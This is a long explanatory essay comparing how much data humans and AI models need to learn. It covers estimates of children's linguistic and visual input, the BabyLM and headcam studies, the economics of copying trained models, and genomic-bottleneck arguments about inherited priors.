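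The compute needed to run a trained model matters too. Knoche accepts that a general intelligence might run on a consumer GPU even if training it took far more compute, though it probably couldn't improve itself much on that hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes predicts that such a model's parameters would eventually leak and that people could then fine-tune it cheaply. Expensive training would delay this but wouldn't prevent it, so developers would also have to protect the finished model from theft.

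### Who gains when less data is enough

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, examine the common assumption that lower data needs would help small companies catch up with large ones. In their model, a system trained on d units of data reaches performance f(d). More data always improves performance, but eventually with diminishing returns. A better method makes d as useful as a larger amount g(d), so performance rises to f(g(d)). This has an access effect, because newcomers can reach a given level of performance with less data, and a performance effect, because everyone gets better results from the data they already have.

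The performance effect may favour large firms. A system that makes users spend 5 per cent more time on a service is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. Some products, such as driverless cars, are worth little until they pass a reliability threshold, and an improvement might get only the companies with the most data past it. Small gains near perfection can also be very valuable. Raising a system's success rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the average number of tasks it completes before its first failure from 99 to 999. A data-rich firm might make that improvement while a newcomer was still moving from 80 to 90 per cent.

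Tucker and colleagues leave the cost of computation out of their model. If Knoche is right about that cost, the case for large firms becomes stronger, since newcomers would need less data but more hardware. In the model, better data efficiency leaves the ranking of firms unchanged only if they all have the same algorithms. Byrnes's scenario violates that assumption, because one small group has an algorithm that nobody else has.

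Wider access also makes misuse easier. Tucker and colleagues note that fake videos of a person would be much less disruptive if each one required thousands of hours of footage, but a system from 2019 could work from as few as 32 frames. They don't conclude that misuse must increase overall, because defenders gain access too, and a tool that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them first. Byrnes is less hopeful that the most powerful organisations would use their AI to protect everyone else. He compares the situation to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments have failed to ban it, despite having plenty of intelligent people and the power to do so.

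## The case that the gap says little about risk

Bouchard and Byrnes disagree about what the gap implies, but both think it implies a lot. There are two arguments against this view. The first is that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, so it reveals little about how well current algorithms learn. The second is that even if machines need vastly more data than people, this hardly matters, because a developer needs to train a model only once and can then copy it. Patel rejects the first argument and accepts much of the second, while Knoche accepts both.

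### An unfair comparison

In the June 2026 essay, Knoche argues that most of the apparent inefficiency "dissolves on closer inspection" into several factors, whose importance varies with the comparison.

One is priors, such as what a teenager already knows about the world before learning to drive. Knoche cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game to hide the cues people normally rely on, for instance by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks. With the main visual cues hidden, players explored almost at random and took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under two. A learning program playing a smaller version was mostly unaffected, because it had never used those cues. So people's speed depends heavily on what they already know. But Knoche's argument requires that a machine with the same knowledge would learn as fast, which the experiment doesn't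 show.

Language models also lack a world model they can practise in. Their reinforcement learning uses only attempts they actually make, whereas the brain probably learns from imagined ones too. Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, and he would find that number important even if all but 100 of them had taken place "in its head". His objection is fair if the question is whether machines learn the way people do, but the 100 real games matter more if the question is how much real experience a machine needs before it can do something dangerous, since the imagined games would require only computing power.

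Knoche stresses network size when discussing driverless cars. Waymo and Tesla already train their systems in world models, so a lack of those can't be the problem. But the network that drives the car has to run on a computer inside it. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, and the brain has over a thousand times as many synapses. Since small networks need more data, Knoche thinks size is probably a major reason why Tesla's cars still fall short of human drivers after 10 billion miles under human supervision.

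Finally, developers have had little commercial reason to save data. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text, but getting new text has usually been cheaper. This is a good explanation for poor sample efficiency on web text, but not on the expert demonstrations that Patel describes, which cost so much that companies have a strong reason to build models that need fewer of them.

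Knoche also doubts that the brain has a better rule for adjusting its connections. The rules that neuroscientists have proposed are designed for slow, noisy cells, and none trains large networks on chips as well as the standard method does. But nobody knows which rule the brain uses, so this is weak evidence.

### How much of the gap is left

Some of these factors can be quantified. Repeating text cuts the data needed by a factor of about four, and by the scaling formula in the previous section, even an infinitely large network would cut it by a factor of only about seven. If the two savings multiply fully, they explain a factor of 28 in a gap of 165,000, leaving a factor of nearly 6,000 for priors, world models and the other missing methods to explain. Knoche relies especially on what children see, hear and touch, which a word count leaves out. If that experience counts for little or nothing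 as training data, most of the gap remains.

Byrnes proposes a fairer comparison, in which any general-purpose learning algorithm that exists today gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He is sure that it couldn't drive like a person, because this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing and somebody would have done it. Knoche replied that the resulting network might be too big for a car, and gave a 60 per cent chance that a hugely enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If the driving were nonstop, that would be about 17,500 hours, which is hundreds of times a teenager's driving practice but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. If all of that waking life counts as training, the machine would be the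 faster learner.

Knoche has shown that the most dramatic ratios are misleading, but not that the fair ratio is small, because nobody has run either test. Knoche also concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing before a machine can learn to drive the way a person does.

Knoche argues, contrary to Byrnes, that none of the factors points to an undiscovered method that would save enormous amounts of both data and computing power at once. Knoche also disagrees with Bouchard, arguing that researchers roughly know what the missing pieces are and mostly have to scale them up and make them work together outside narrow settings.

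"Roughly know" is compatible with very different timelines. One commenter says the problem is solved only in the sense that the transformer was solved twenty years before anyone published it. Another points out that a working prototype could appear at any time and reach the largest models within a year, as reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems did during 2025. Both could be right, in which case the missing pieces could be ordinary and still take decades to arrive, or arrive with little warning. Knoche also treats them as relevant to safety, and wants alignment researchers to pay more attention to systems that plan inside a world model, because such systems would have different safety properties from today's.

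### Paying once for a skill

The second argument works even if Knoche is wrong about all of this. Every new human employee has to learn the job, but a trained model can be copied, and each copy needs only the computing power to run it. Knoche makes this argument too, saying that machines could stay a hundred times less data-efficient than people indefinitely without preventing rapid automation.

Here is an invented example. Training a model to check customs forms costs $10 million, and customers then use it 10 million times, so the training costs one dollar per form. In general, each use costs

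F/n + c

where F is the cost of training, n is the number of uses, and c is the cost of running the model once. If c is 50 cents, each form costs $1.50. Now suppose somebody invents a learner that needs a hundredth of the data and costs a hundredth as much to train. The price falls to 51 cents. If a human clerk charges $20 a form, either machine takes the clerk's job, and the better learner has made no difference to the outcome.

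With only 20,000 forms to check, the first machine costs about $500 a form and the second $5.50, so the clerk keeps the job until the second machine is available. The first machine doesn't become cheaper than the clerk until it has checked about 513,000 forms. Data-hungry machines therefore won't replace people at rare tasks as long as each task needs its own training. But n should include every task that benefits from the training. If learning to check customs forms also helps with tax returns and insurance claims, the training cost can be spread across all three.

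The calculation also fails when the task keeps changing. If the form changes every month and the 10 million uses are spread over a hundred months, each version gets 100,000 uses, and full retraining each time costs $100 a form. If retraining takes longer than a month, the model is always out of date, whatever the price. In practice the developer could probably update the old model for much less than $10 million, or just put the new rules in the prompt. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists many ways developers already use the prompt like this, such as instruction files and automatic summaries of earlier conversations, though the model itself learns nothing permanent from them.

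Researchers at Google have built experimental models that keep adjusting some of their parameters during use, though the largest one they trained from scratch had only 1.3 billion parameters. This could help with changing tasks, but it would make copying less economical. Providers keep c low by running many customers' requests through the same parameters at once, which stops working when each customer's copy has learned different things. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that the first uses will be those where a provider can compute an update once and share it among many users. People disagree about how soon learning on the job will work well. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel and Sutskever both regarded it as a major obstacle in 2025, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sounded more hopeful.

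For some tasks, the formula has no value for F because no amount of spending has yet produced the skill. Reed's unrecorded negotiations are one example, and robotics is another. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but even millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended physical work.

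Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats spending on ready-made skills as a clue to how far off better learners are. Patel argues that training models in purpose-built environments for skills like using Excel would be doomed if a machine that learned like a person were close, so it makes little sense to be enthusiastic about this training and also expect such a machine soon. The customs example suggests otherwise. At 10 million forms a year, the $10 million training would pay for itself in under three weeks, so a company that expected a human-like learner in two years should still buy it now.

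### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lay the foundations for today's neural networks, describes another advantage of copies in the abstract of his MIT lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). Thousands of identical agents each look at different data and work out how their parameters should change. They average the changes, so every copy benefits from data that only one of them saw. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him comparing this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

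Pooling practice across copies of a system saves time, but it doesn't reduce the data needed. If a skill takes a million hours of practice, 10,000 copies can complete them in 100 hours, or a little over four days. The system is still just as sample-inefficient, but the danger of progress too fast to manage depends on how much time learning takes. Pooling only works where the copies can practise separately. Ten thousand copies can each attempt the same programming problem, for example, but they can't each try a different approach in the same merger negotiation.

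Hinton was also describing training. The copies that customers use don't normally change their parameters, so what one works out in a conversation doesn't reach the others unless the developer includes it in a later round of training.

*The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that Hinton also argued that systems like GPT-4 learn new things very quickly once they have been trained, much as a physicist takes in a new experimental result faster than a school student would. Knoche made the same point about priors three years later. The point has held up well for tasks that a model can pick up within a conversation, but much less well for skills that require further training.

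Hinton also suggested that GPT-4 might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do, since it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections but knew hundreds of times more than any one person. But that comparison measures knowledge per connection, while sample efficiency is knowledge per example. A small network trained on a huge amount of text will do well on the first measure and badly on the second, whether or not its learning algorithm is good.

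### Costs that an attacker can ignore

The copying argument bears on risk only if dangerous skills are among those that expensive training can produce. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 are good evidence that such training can lead to original work, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers. Parts of hacking are similar, because a program can check whether a break-in succeeded. The argument is much weaker for a skill like persuading a legislature, which a program can't check in the same way.

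When the training works, the argument is stronger for misuse than for jobs. A customs business has to process hundreds of thousands of forms to recover the cost of training, but a government that wants to shut down a rival's power grid might pay $10 million to do it once. Often it wouldn't have to pay even that much, because developers have already trained models to program in order to serve millions of ordinary customers.

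## How much data a person receives while growing up

In arguing against the gap, Knoche relies heavily on experience that a word count leaves out. A person learns from a tiny fraction of the words a language model trains on, but a 12-year-old may already have received more information through the eyes than all of a leading model's training text contains. Which count matters depends on how much of that visual information helps a person learn. Researchers have studied this by estimating the amounts and by training machines on what real children saw and heard.

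### Words

The Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives a high and a low estimate of how many words a person hears and reads while growing up. At the high end, a child hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and a little over 200 million by twenty. Reading two or three books a week for ten to fifteen years adds about 10 million words a year, so a 20-year-old who reads this much may have taken in 400 million. At the low end, children in homes with little conversation hear about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five. Frank estimates that they reach 30 million by twenty if they read little, though 240 months at that rate is only 24 million. These children can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

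Other common figures fall inside this range. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) used day-long recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months and found, in Knoche's summary, a few million adult words a year, which suggests tens of millions by the age of twelve. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, round this up to 100 million by thirteen. Patel's 2,000 words an hour, over sixteen waking hours a day, comes to 210 million by eighteen. That is almost exactly Frank's high rate, so it describes a talkative home better than a typical one. Patel also counts each word as one token. At three quarters of a word per token, 210 million words are 280 million tokens, which reduces the data gap between a person and DeepSeek's largest model from 165,000-fold to about 118,000-fold.

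Until recently, nobody had recorded several children at home nearly every day for years. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and ran them for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. Software picked out the minutes when an infant was in the room and somebody was talking. For the eight children whose recordings the team has fully processed, this left about 1,500 to 6,200 hours each. According to Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, the transcripts contain 6 to 27 million words per child. One child, whom the researchers call Coral, heard about 10 million tokens a year, not far below Frank's high rate.

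These counts have weaknesses too. The software's transcripts had a word error rate of 51 per cent when compared with a human transcriber's. However, two human transcribers disagreed almost as much (49 per cent), and the software's total word counts tracked the human ones well. The recordings also miss everything a child heard outside the home and include talk that the child may have ignored.

The ratio of a model's training data to a person's depends on the person. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words. That is about 62,000 times what a 20-year-old who reads a lot has met, by Frank's estimate. It is about 800,000 times the figure for a 20-year-old from a quiet home who seldom reads, and 4 million times the figure for a five-year-old from such a home. Frank's own range in 2023 was three to five orders of magnitude, but the largest corpus he mentioned had 3.6 trillion tokens,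 and corpora have grown about ninefold since. Patel's "close to a million fold" is on the high side, since Patel's figures give a ratio of 50,000 for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one of 100 trillion.

The best age to choose is the age at which people can do the task being compared. A five-year-old is a fair comparison for simple conversation, but not for writing software.

### Signals from the eyes

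Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, argued in a 2024 talk at Harvard that children receive far more data than language models do. His calculation multiplies the nerve fibres that run from the eyes to the brain by the data each carries and by a four-year-old's waking life so far:

2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds an hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

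This is 1.15 petabytes, or 1,150 terabytes. LeCun compared it with 10 trillion tokens of text, which take up 20 terabytes at two bytes per token, so the four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data.

The arithmetic is right, but Knoche corrects several of the inputs. The most important is the rate per fibre. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured the signals that leave a guinea pig's retina when it sees natural scenes, and estimated from them that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through about a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre, whereas LeCun's 10 bytes are 80. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so Knoche counts the second eye as adding only a fifth to what the first one sends. By the age of twelve, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which gives

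1,000,000 fibres × 10 bits a second × 1.2 × 200,000,000 seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

or 300 terabytes.

For the AI's training data, Knoche uses a newer corpus of 40 trillion tokens. A token takes 16 bits to store, but English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information, so a four-character token carries about four. The corpus therefore contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the 12-year-old has received 15 times as many. Knoche thinks hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might double that.

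The comparison is still uneven, because Knoche has removed nearly all the predictability from the text but not from the images. As Knoche acknowledges, the retina's output still contains a lot of repetition over longer periods, because most of what a child sees this minute was there a minute ago. At the corrected rate, an hour spent looking around the same bedroom yields 4.3 × 10¹⁰ bits, as many bits as 11 billion tokens of text. That is nearly 40 times all the language Patel thinks a person meets by adulthood. A child surely learns something in that hour, but it's hard to believe they learn as much as they would from several lifetimes of conversation.

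Patel counts the same experience in tokens and reaches the opposite result. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person senses tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, well below 33 trillion. That is roughly 25 to 2,600 tokens per waking second. Models that take in pictures often use a few hundred tokens for each, so Patel's range is equivalent to between one picture every ten seconds and ten pictures a second. Knoche also claims that, in this sort of token, a child's non-verbal experience plausibly matches or exceeds a leading model's corpus. That claim is much easier to defend in bits, because a child would have to take in 165,000 tokens every waking second to reach 33 trillion by the age of twelve.

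### What people use and what they keep

Other researchers have estimated how much information a person acts on or retains. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue that people act on only about 10 bits a second, although their senses gather about a billion. A very fast typist, for example, types ten characters a second at about one bit each. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi (2019) estimated that an adult has to remember about 1.5 megabytes to know English, nearly all of it word meanings.

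These estimates are far apart. The table converts each one to bits and compares it with Knoche's corpus of 40 trillion tokens. The last row is for an adult, and the others are for a 12-year-old.

| Quantity | Bits | Comparison with the text corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the senses gather, at a billion bits a second | 2 × 10¹⁷ | Person ahead by 1,250 |
| Signals from the eyes, at LeCun's rate | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | Person ahead by 200 |
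| Signals from the eyes, at the measured rate | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | Person ahead by 15 |
| Information acted on, at 10 bits a second | 2 × 10⁹ | Corpus ahead by 80,000 |
| 100 million words | 5 × 10⁸ | Corpus ahead by 300,000 |
| Knowledge of a language | 1.2 × 10⁷ | Corpus ahead by 13 million |

The estimates span ten orders of magnitude because they measure the data at different stages of processing, and nearly all of it is discarded between the first stage and the last. The light-sensitive cells of the eye collect an enormous amount, the retina compresses it before sending it to the brain, the brain ignores most of what arrives, and very little of the rest becomes lasting knowledge.

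None of these numbers measures how much data a person needs for a particular task. The sensory totals are too high because they include input that has nothing to do with the task. Zheng and Meister's figure is probably too low because it measures what people do rather than what they learn. An infant learning to judge depth may take in a lot of information that doesn't show in its behaviour at the time. The 1.5 megabytes is an estimate of what remains after learning, so it is best compared with what a model stores. But a model's parameters also hold facts, programming skills and much else that Mollica and Piantadosi didn't try to count in people.

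### People who grow up with less

If the amount of sensory data explained human intelligence, people who receive much less of it should be less intelligent. Patel points out that blind and deaf people may lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same objection to Knoche, and adds people who are both deaf and blind. He recalls, without having checked, that sight provides more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, and sight and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. He argues that anyone who compares sensory data with training corpora should include blind and deafblind people in the comparison.

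On Byrnes's percentages, if sight provides 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of twelve and at least 99 per cent of the total, a blind child receives at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits through the other senses. A deafblind child receives about half that. These totals are about a seventh and a thirteenth of the text corpus. The objection therefore overturns the claim that people need more data than models get, but measured in bits, models get around ten times as much data as these children, rather than the hundred thousand times found by counting words. If the other senses carry as much as sight, as Knoche suggests they might, a blind child still receives 15 times as much data as the corpus contains. Restoring the gap found by counting words would require arguing that touch, movement and the other remaining senses hardly count either, and no group of people grows up without those.

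One can reply that the senses largely duplicate one another. A child can learn the shape of a cup by looking at it or by holding it, so losing one sense does little harm to learning as long as another provides the same facts. This plausibly explains how experience of the world could matter a lot even though no single sense is essential. But anyone who makes this reply also accepts Patel's main point, because if a hundredth of the data is enough, the volume of the rest can't be what makes people learn efficiently.

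Another reply is that people choose much of their data. A blind child who is curious about an object can pick it up, turn it over and shake it, whereas a language model's pretraining text is fixed in advance. One commenter on Knoche's essay stresses that people can look for exactly the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* also cites active exploration as a reason children learn language so fast. This could explain how people learn a lot from a small amount of data, but it concerns the data's quality, so it doesn't support counting every bit the eyes send.

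Helen Keller, the most famous deafblind person, is a weaker example than she seems because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. At eleven waking hours a day and Knoche's corrected rate, her eyes had by then sent her brain about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is more than the text corpus contains. People blind from birth are a much better test. Patel's example of deaf people who sign and read is less clear, since a child in a signing family can take part in conversation all day, and Patel doesn't estimate how much language such a child receives. Frank's example of children from quiet homes supports the same point, and Frank gives figures.

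Byrnes also objects that the comparison counts a child's vision but leaves out the pictures and video that many leading models train on, which he guesses would add a lot. Including them would reduce the sighted child's lead, but the size of the reduction again depends on how one counts the data in a picture.

What a person inherits could also explain why so little data is enough, and the same is true whether one counts words or bits.

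### Models trained on a child's share of text

Researchers can sidestep some of these problems by giving a machine the amount of data a child gets and seeing what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge does this for words. As The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* explains, entrants train a model on a set of either 100 million or 10 million words, which includes transcripts of adults talking to children. They may use any design and process the data however they like, and the organisers then run the models on a surprise test. (The Transmitter puts ordinary training sets, at a trillion words, at 1,000 times a 13-year-old's experience. With the challenge's figure of 100 million, the ratio is 10,000.)

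After the first round, in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning models had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar, short language-understanding tasks and generalisation. The results show that a machine can learn some parts of language from about as many words as a child receives, but not that the small models could do everything the large ones could.

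The methods that worked mostly did not resemble how children learn. One of the winning entries in 2023 remixed sentences from the training set to make extra examples, which a 2024 participant writing in The Transmitter compares to talking to yourself. GPT-BERT, which won with both dataset sizes in 2024, combined two familiar training exercises, predicting the next word and filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. Many teams tried starting with simple text and moving on to harder text, as schools do, with little success. An exception was a 2024 entry by Suchir Salhan and colleagues, who changed which words they hid instead of rearranging the text. Their model had to guess nouns and verbs first and words such as "the" and "and" later, and it improved in several languages.

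In 2024 the organisers also let teams train on pictures paired with text. If sensory experience explains why children learn efficiently, this should have helped, but no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. This is only weak evidence against Knoche, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects and watching people use them, and this was the first attempt.

The organisers also found that entries that used more computation generally did better, as Knoche's account would predict. Many models were trained repeatedly on the same text, and for the third round, in November 2025, the organisers limited them to ten passes. Without such a limit, a model given 100 million words of text could process many billions by repeating it, so it is debatable how closely its data resembled a child's.

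Frank is much less impressed by what models learn from so little text. In August 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers begin producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words," he said, "you get a nonsense generator". OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, so a newer design might do better. Frank had also noted in 2023 that children can work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a short explanation, whereas models trained on human-sized amounts of text showed no in-context learning at all.

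These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Choosing the more grammatical of two sentences is much easier than producing a sensible one, and working out a new game is harder still. Frank warns that part of the gap may come from unequal tests, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models complex ones without help. He doesn't expect fairer tests to remove the gap, because adults pass most of the tests designed for language models after hearing or reading far fewer words than the models.

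The kind of text also matters. Frank worries that even the best design might fail on 100 million words if few of them come from real conversation about what is going on around the speaker, and the main archive of such conversations, CHILDES, is too small to train a large model. He mentions TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Quite small models trained on it become surprisingly competent, but a large language model wrote the stories, so the small models benefit indirectly from the text the large one was trained on.

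### Models trained on recordings of children

Text alone can give a machine the words a child hears, but not the things they refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tried to supply both, using video from a camera that a boy named Sam wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of footage covered about 1 per cent of his waking life, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, and contained about 250,000 words, counting repeats. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* lists more than 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances in the dataset.

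Vong and colleagues trained a generic neural network to associate each frame with the speech heard at the time. Given a word and four pictures from Sam's footage, it picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With pictures of objects from outside the footage, it managed about 35 per cent. Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist who was not involved in the work, said in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* that infants may not need much specialised built-in machinery to learn words this way.

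That is a remarkable result for 250,000 words, which by Frank's figures is between a tenth and a hundredth of what a child has heard by age two. But the test covered only 22 categories of object, while a typical two-year-old knows about 300 words, according to Scientific American. The network was also given transcripts, so it didn't have to work out where one word ends and the next begins.

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues used the recordings from the 1,000-day project to train a separate model for each of eight children. Each model started from random parameters, with no knowledge of language. It has an encoder that cuts speech into 20-millisecond pieces and sorts them into 512 types of sound, and a decoder that learns to predict which type comes next. When the decoder can reliably predict a whole sequence, the model adds it to a dictionary. The models received each child's speech in the order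 the child heard it, and at the end of every simulated day they went back over samples of earlier speech, mostly from recent days.

After 15 months, Coral's model could distinguish 38 of the 39 English sounds that the researchers tested. Coral's carers reported that the child understood 97 of the 649 words on a standard vocabulary list at the age of one, and the model had learned 91. Across all eight children, the models reached vocabulary milestones within an average of 22 days of the child. The models eventually learned thousands of words from the wider recordings.

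The amount of speech greatly affected how many words Coral's model learned. With 70 per cent of each day's speech, it learned about 90 per cent as many words from the list as with the full amount. With 30 per cent, it learned only 80 words in two years, and with 10 per cent it learned none. Across the full range of words in the recordings, halving the data cut the model's vocabulary by about four fifths. A child from one of Frank's quiet homes hears about a tenth as much speech as one from a talkative home but still learns to talk, so this model seems to need more speech than some children do.

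Repetition mattered just as much, because Coral's model had to process each day's speech about 25 to 30 times, counting the replay, before it learned at a realistic rate. At 10 million tokens a year, that makes 250 to 300 million tokens per simulated year, about as many as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. So the model matches a child's data only if replay isn't counted, and Byrnes rejects that way of counting when he insists on including AlphaZero's games against itself. The team based the idea of replay on evidence about memory and sleep, but set the amount to fit each child.

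That fitting also makes the close match in timing less impressive. The researchers adjusted three settings for each child (the amount of replay, the speed of learning and how often the model updated its parameters), but summarised each child's progress with a curve that needs only two numbers. With that much freedom, it is unsurprising that the timing matched fairly well. The models matched the steepness of the children's curves only partly. The evidence that a general-purpose network can learn these words at all from one child's recordings is stronger, because adjusting those settings wouldn't help if the recordings lacked the necessary patterns.

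The models' task was still easier than the child's. Their audio came from a speech synthesiser reading the transcripts aloud, so it contained no barking dogs or people talking over each other. A model counted as having learned a word if it correctly predicted the word's sounds in at least 15 places, whereas the carers reported which words a child understood. Coral's model could predict the sounds of "cup" without connecting the word to any object.

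*Science* published the study in November 2026. Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reports on the Russian science site N+1 that the researchers plan to add gestures and facial expressions next. That would be a better test of Knoche's argument. If richer experience makes children efficient learners, a model also trained on these cues should learn the same words from noticeably less speech.

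## Whether pretraining does the work that evolution did for people

One explanation for the gap is that natural selection shaped animal brains for hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn starts with priors that suit the world, whereas a neural network starts with random weights. Pretraining then has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, so it is unfair to compare a model's 33 trillion tokens with what one person hears and reads. On this view, a pretrained model corresponds to an educated adult, and we should judge its sample efficiency by how much data it needs after pretraining.

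The comparison with evolution explains the gap in sample efficiency only if people inherit much of what pretraining gives a model, and if a machine with the same inheritance would learn about as quickly as a person. Knoche, who relies on the argument, admits that citing evolution leaves open what it put into the genome and how that helps.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible DNA letters and so carries 2 bits, which gives the whole genome 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a paper on differences between individual brains, compares this to a compact disc. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Storing a single bit for each would take nearly 17,000 times as much space as the genome has, even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability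 through a genomic bottleneck*, put the shortfall for the cortex at five to six orders of magnitude.

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has room to specify how all its neurons connect. The worm's 302 neurons allow about 90,000 possible connections, and its genome holds 200 million bits, enough to list them all more than 2,000 times.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rejects the comparison between evolution and pretraining because the genome is too small to hold the parameters that evolution supposedly pretrained. The largest models take up terabytes, while Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes. That figure is four times too large, and correcting it strengthens the argument. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's largest model takes up 3.2 terabytes, as much as 4,000 genomes.

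This rules out the idea that evolution gave us a finished network, but the genome's 750 megabytes can still hold a lot of inherited knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 1.5 megabytes for a knowledge of English would fit into it 500 times. Animals clearly inherit some abilities. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to looming shapes.

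### Rules instead of connections

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that the genome holds compressed instructions for wiring the brain. He attributes most animal behaviour to this inherited wiring rather than to clever learning algorithms, and says the wiring also lets animals learn very rapidly. Wiring rules can be extremely short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Under other rules, a neuron connects to cells that carry a particular molecule on their surface.

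Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, used artificial networks to test whether rules like these can produce a network that does anything complicated. They gave every neuron in a large network a short binary label, representing the molecules on its surface. A much smaller "genomic" network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the large network. The researchers briefly trained the large network on a task, adjusted the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from it, and repeated this many times.

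Genomic networks with 1,973 parameters could build a network with 636,010 parameters for recognising handwritten digits. The larger network got 94 per cent of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network and 10 per cent for guessing. When the genomic networks had only 613 parameters, the figure was 79 per cent. Colour photographs were harder. With 92-fold compression, the network began at 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full training. In the video game BeamRider, 3,500-fold compression did little harm.

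A small genome can therefore give a much larger network useful abilities from the start, although a human brain would need at least 17,000-fold compression. The procedure also writes what a network learned in its lifetime back into its genome, which biology can't do.

On the photographs, the networks with a genome started out better but, less expectedly, then improved at the same rate as networks that had reached the same score from random numbers. The photograph genome did speed up learning on a different task. Networks built from it learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training data, compared with about 20 passes from random numbers. But a genome for recognising digits slightly slowed a network that had to recognise clothes. In these experiments, inheritance sped up later learning only when the new task shared features with the old one, and pretraining has the same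 advantage and the same limit. This is not enough to support Zador's claim that innate wiring makes animals rapid learners.

The genome might instead specify how to learn. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which are the quantities that learning is meant to reduce. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher whom Patel interviewed, thinks the loss functions matter more. They needn't take up much of the genome. Relatively few genes could specify a signal that makes faces rewarding to look at, and that signal could still direct an infant's attention for months, giving the child a lot of data about people. Byrnes has written extensively about inherited rewards, but according to Knoche, he thinks they explain little of human sample efficiency and attributes most of it to the undiscovered learning method.

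If evolution mainly supplied a way of learning, its counterpart in AI is the work of the engineers who chose the network design, the training procedure and the goal of predicting the next token. Pretraining would then correspond only to childhood. It would be fair to compare 33 trillion tokens with one person's experience, apart from differences in what the data contains, and evolution's design would look better than ours.

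This supports Byrnes's argument, because a full description of a far more sample-efficient learner fits into 750 megabytes. But a short description can be very hard to find. Shuvaev and colleagues describe evolution as a slow and inefficient search that succeeded by testing huge numbers of individuals in parallel for hundreds of millions of years. A short description also doesn't imply that the learner needs little computation, since a few lines of code can specify a computation of any length.

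### People without their usual cues

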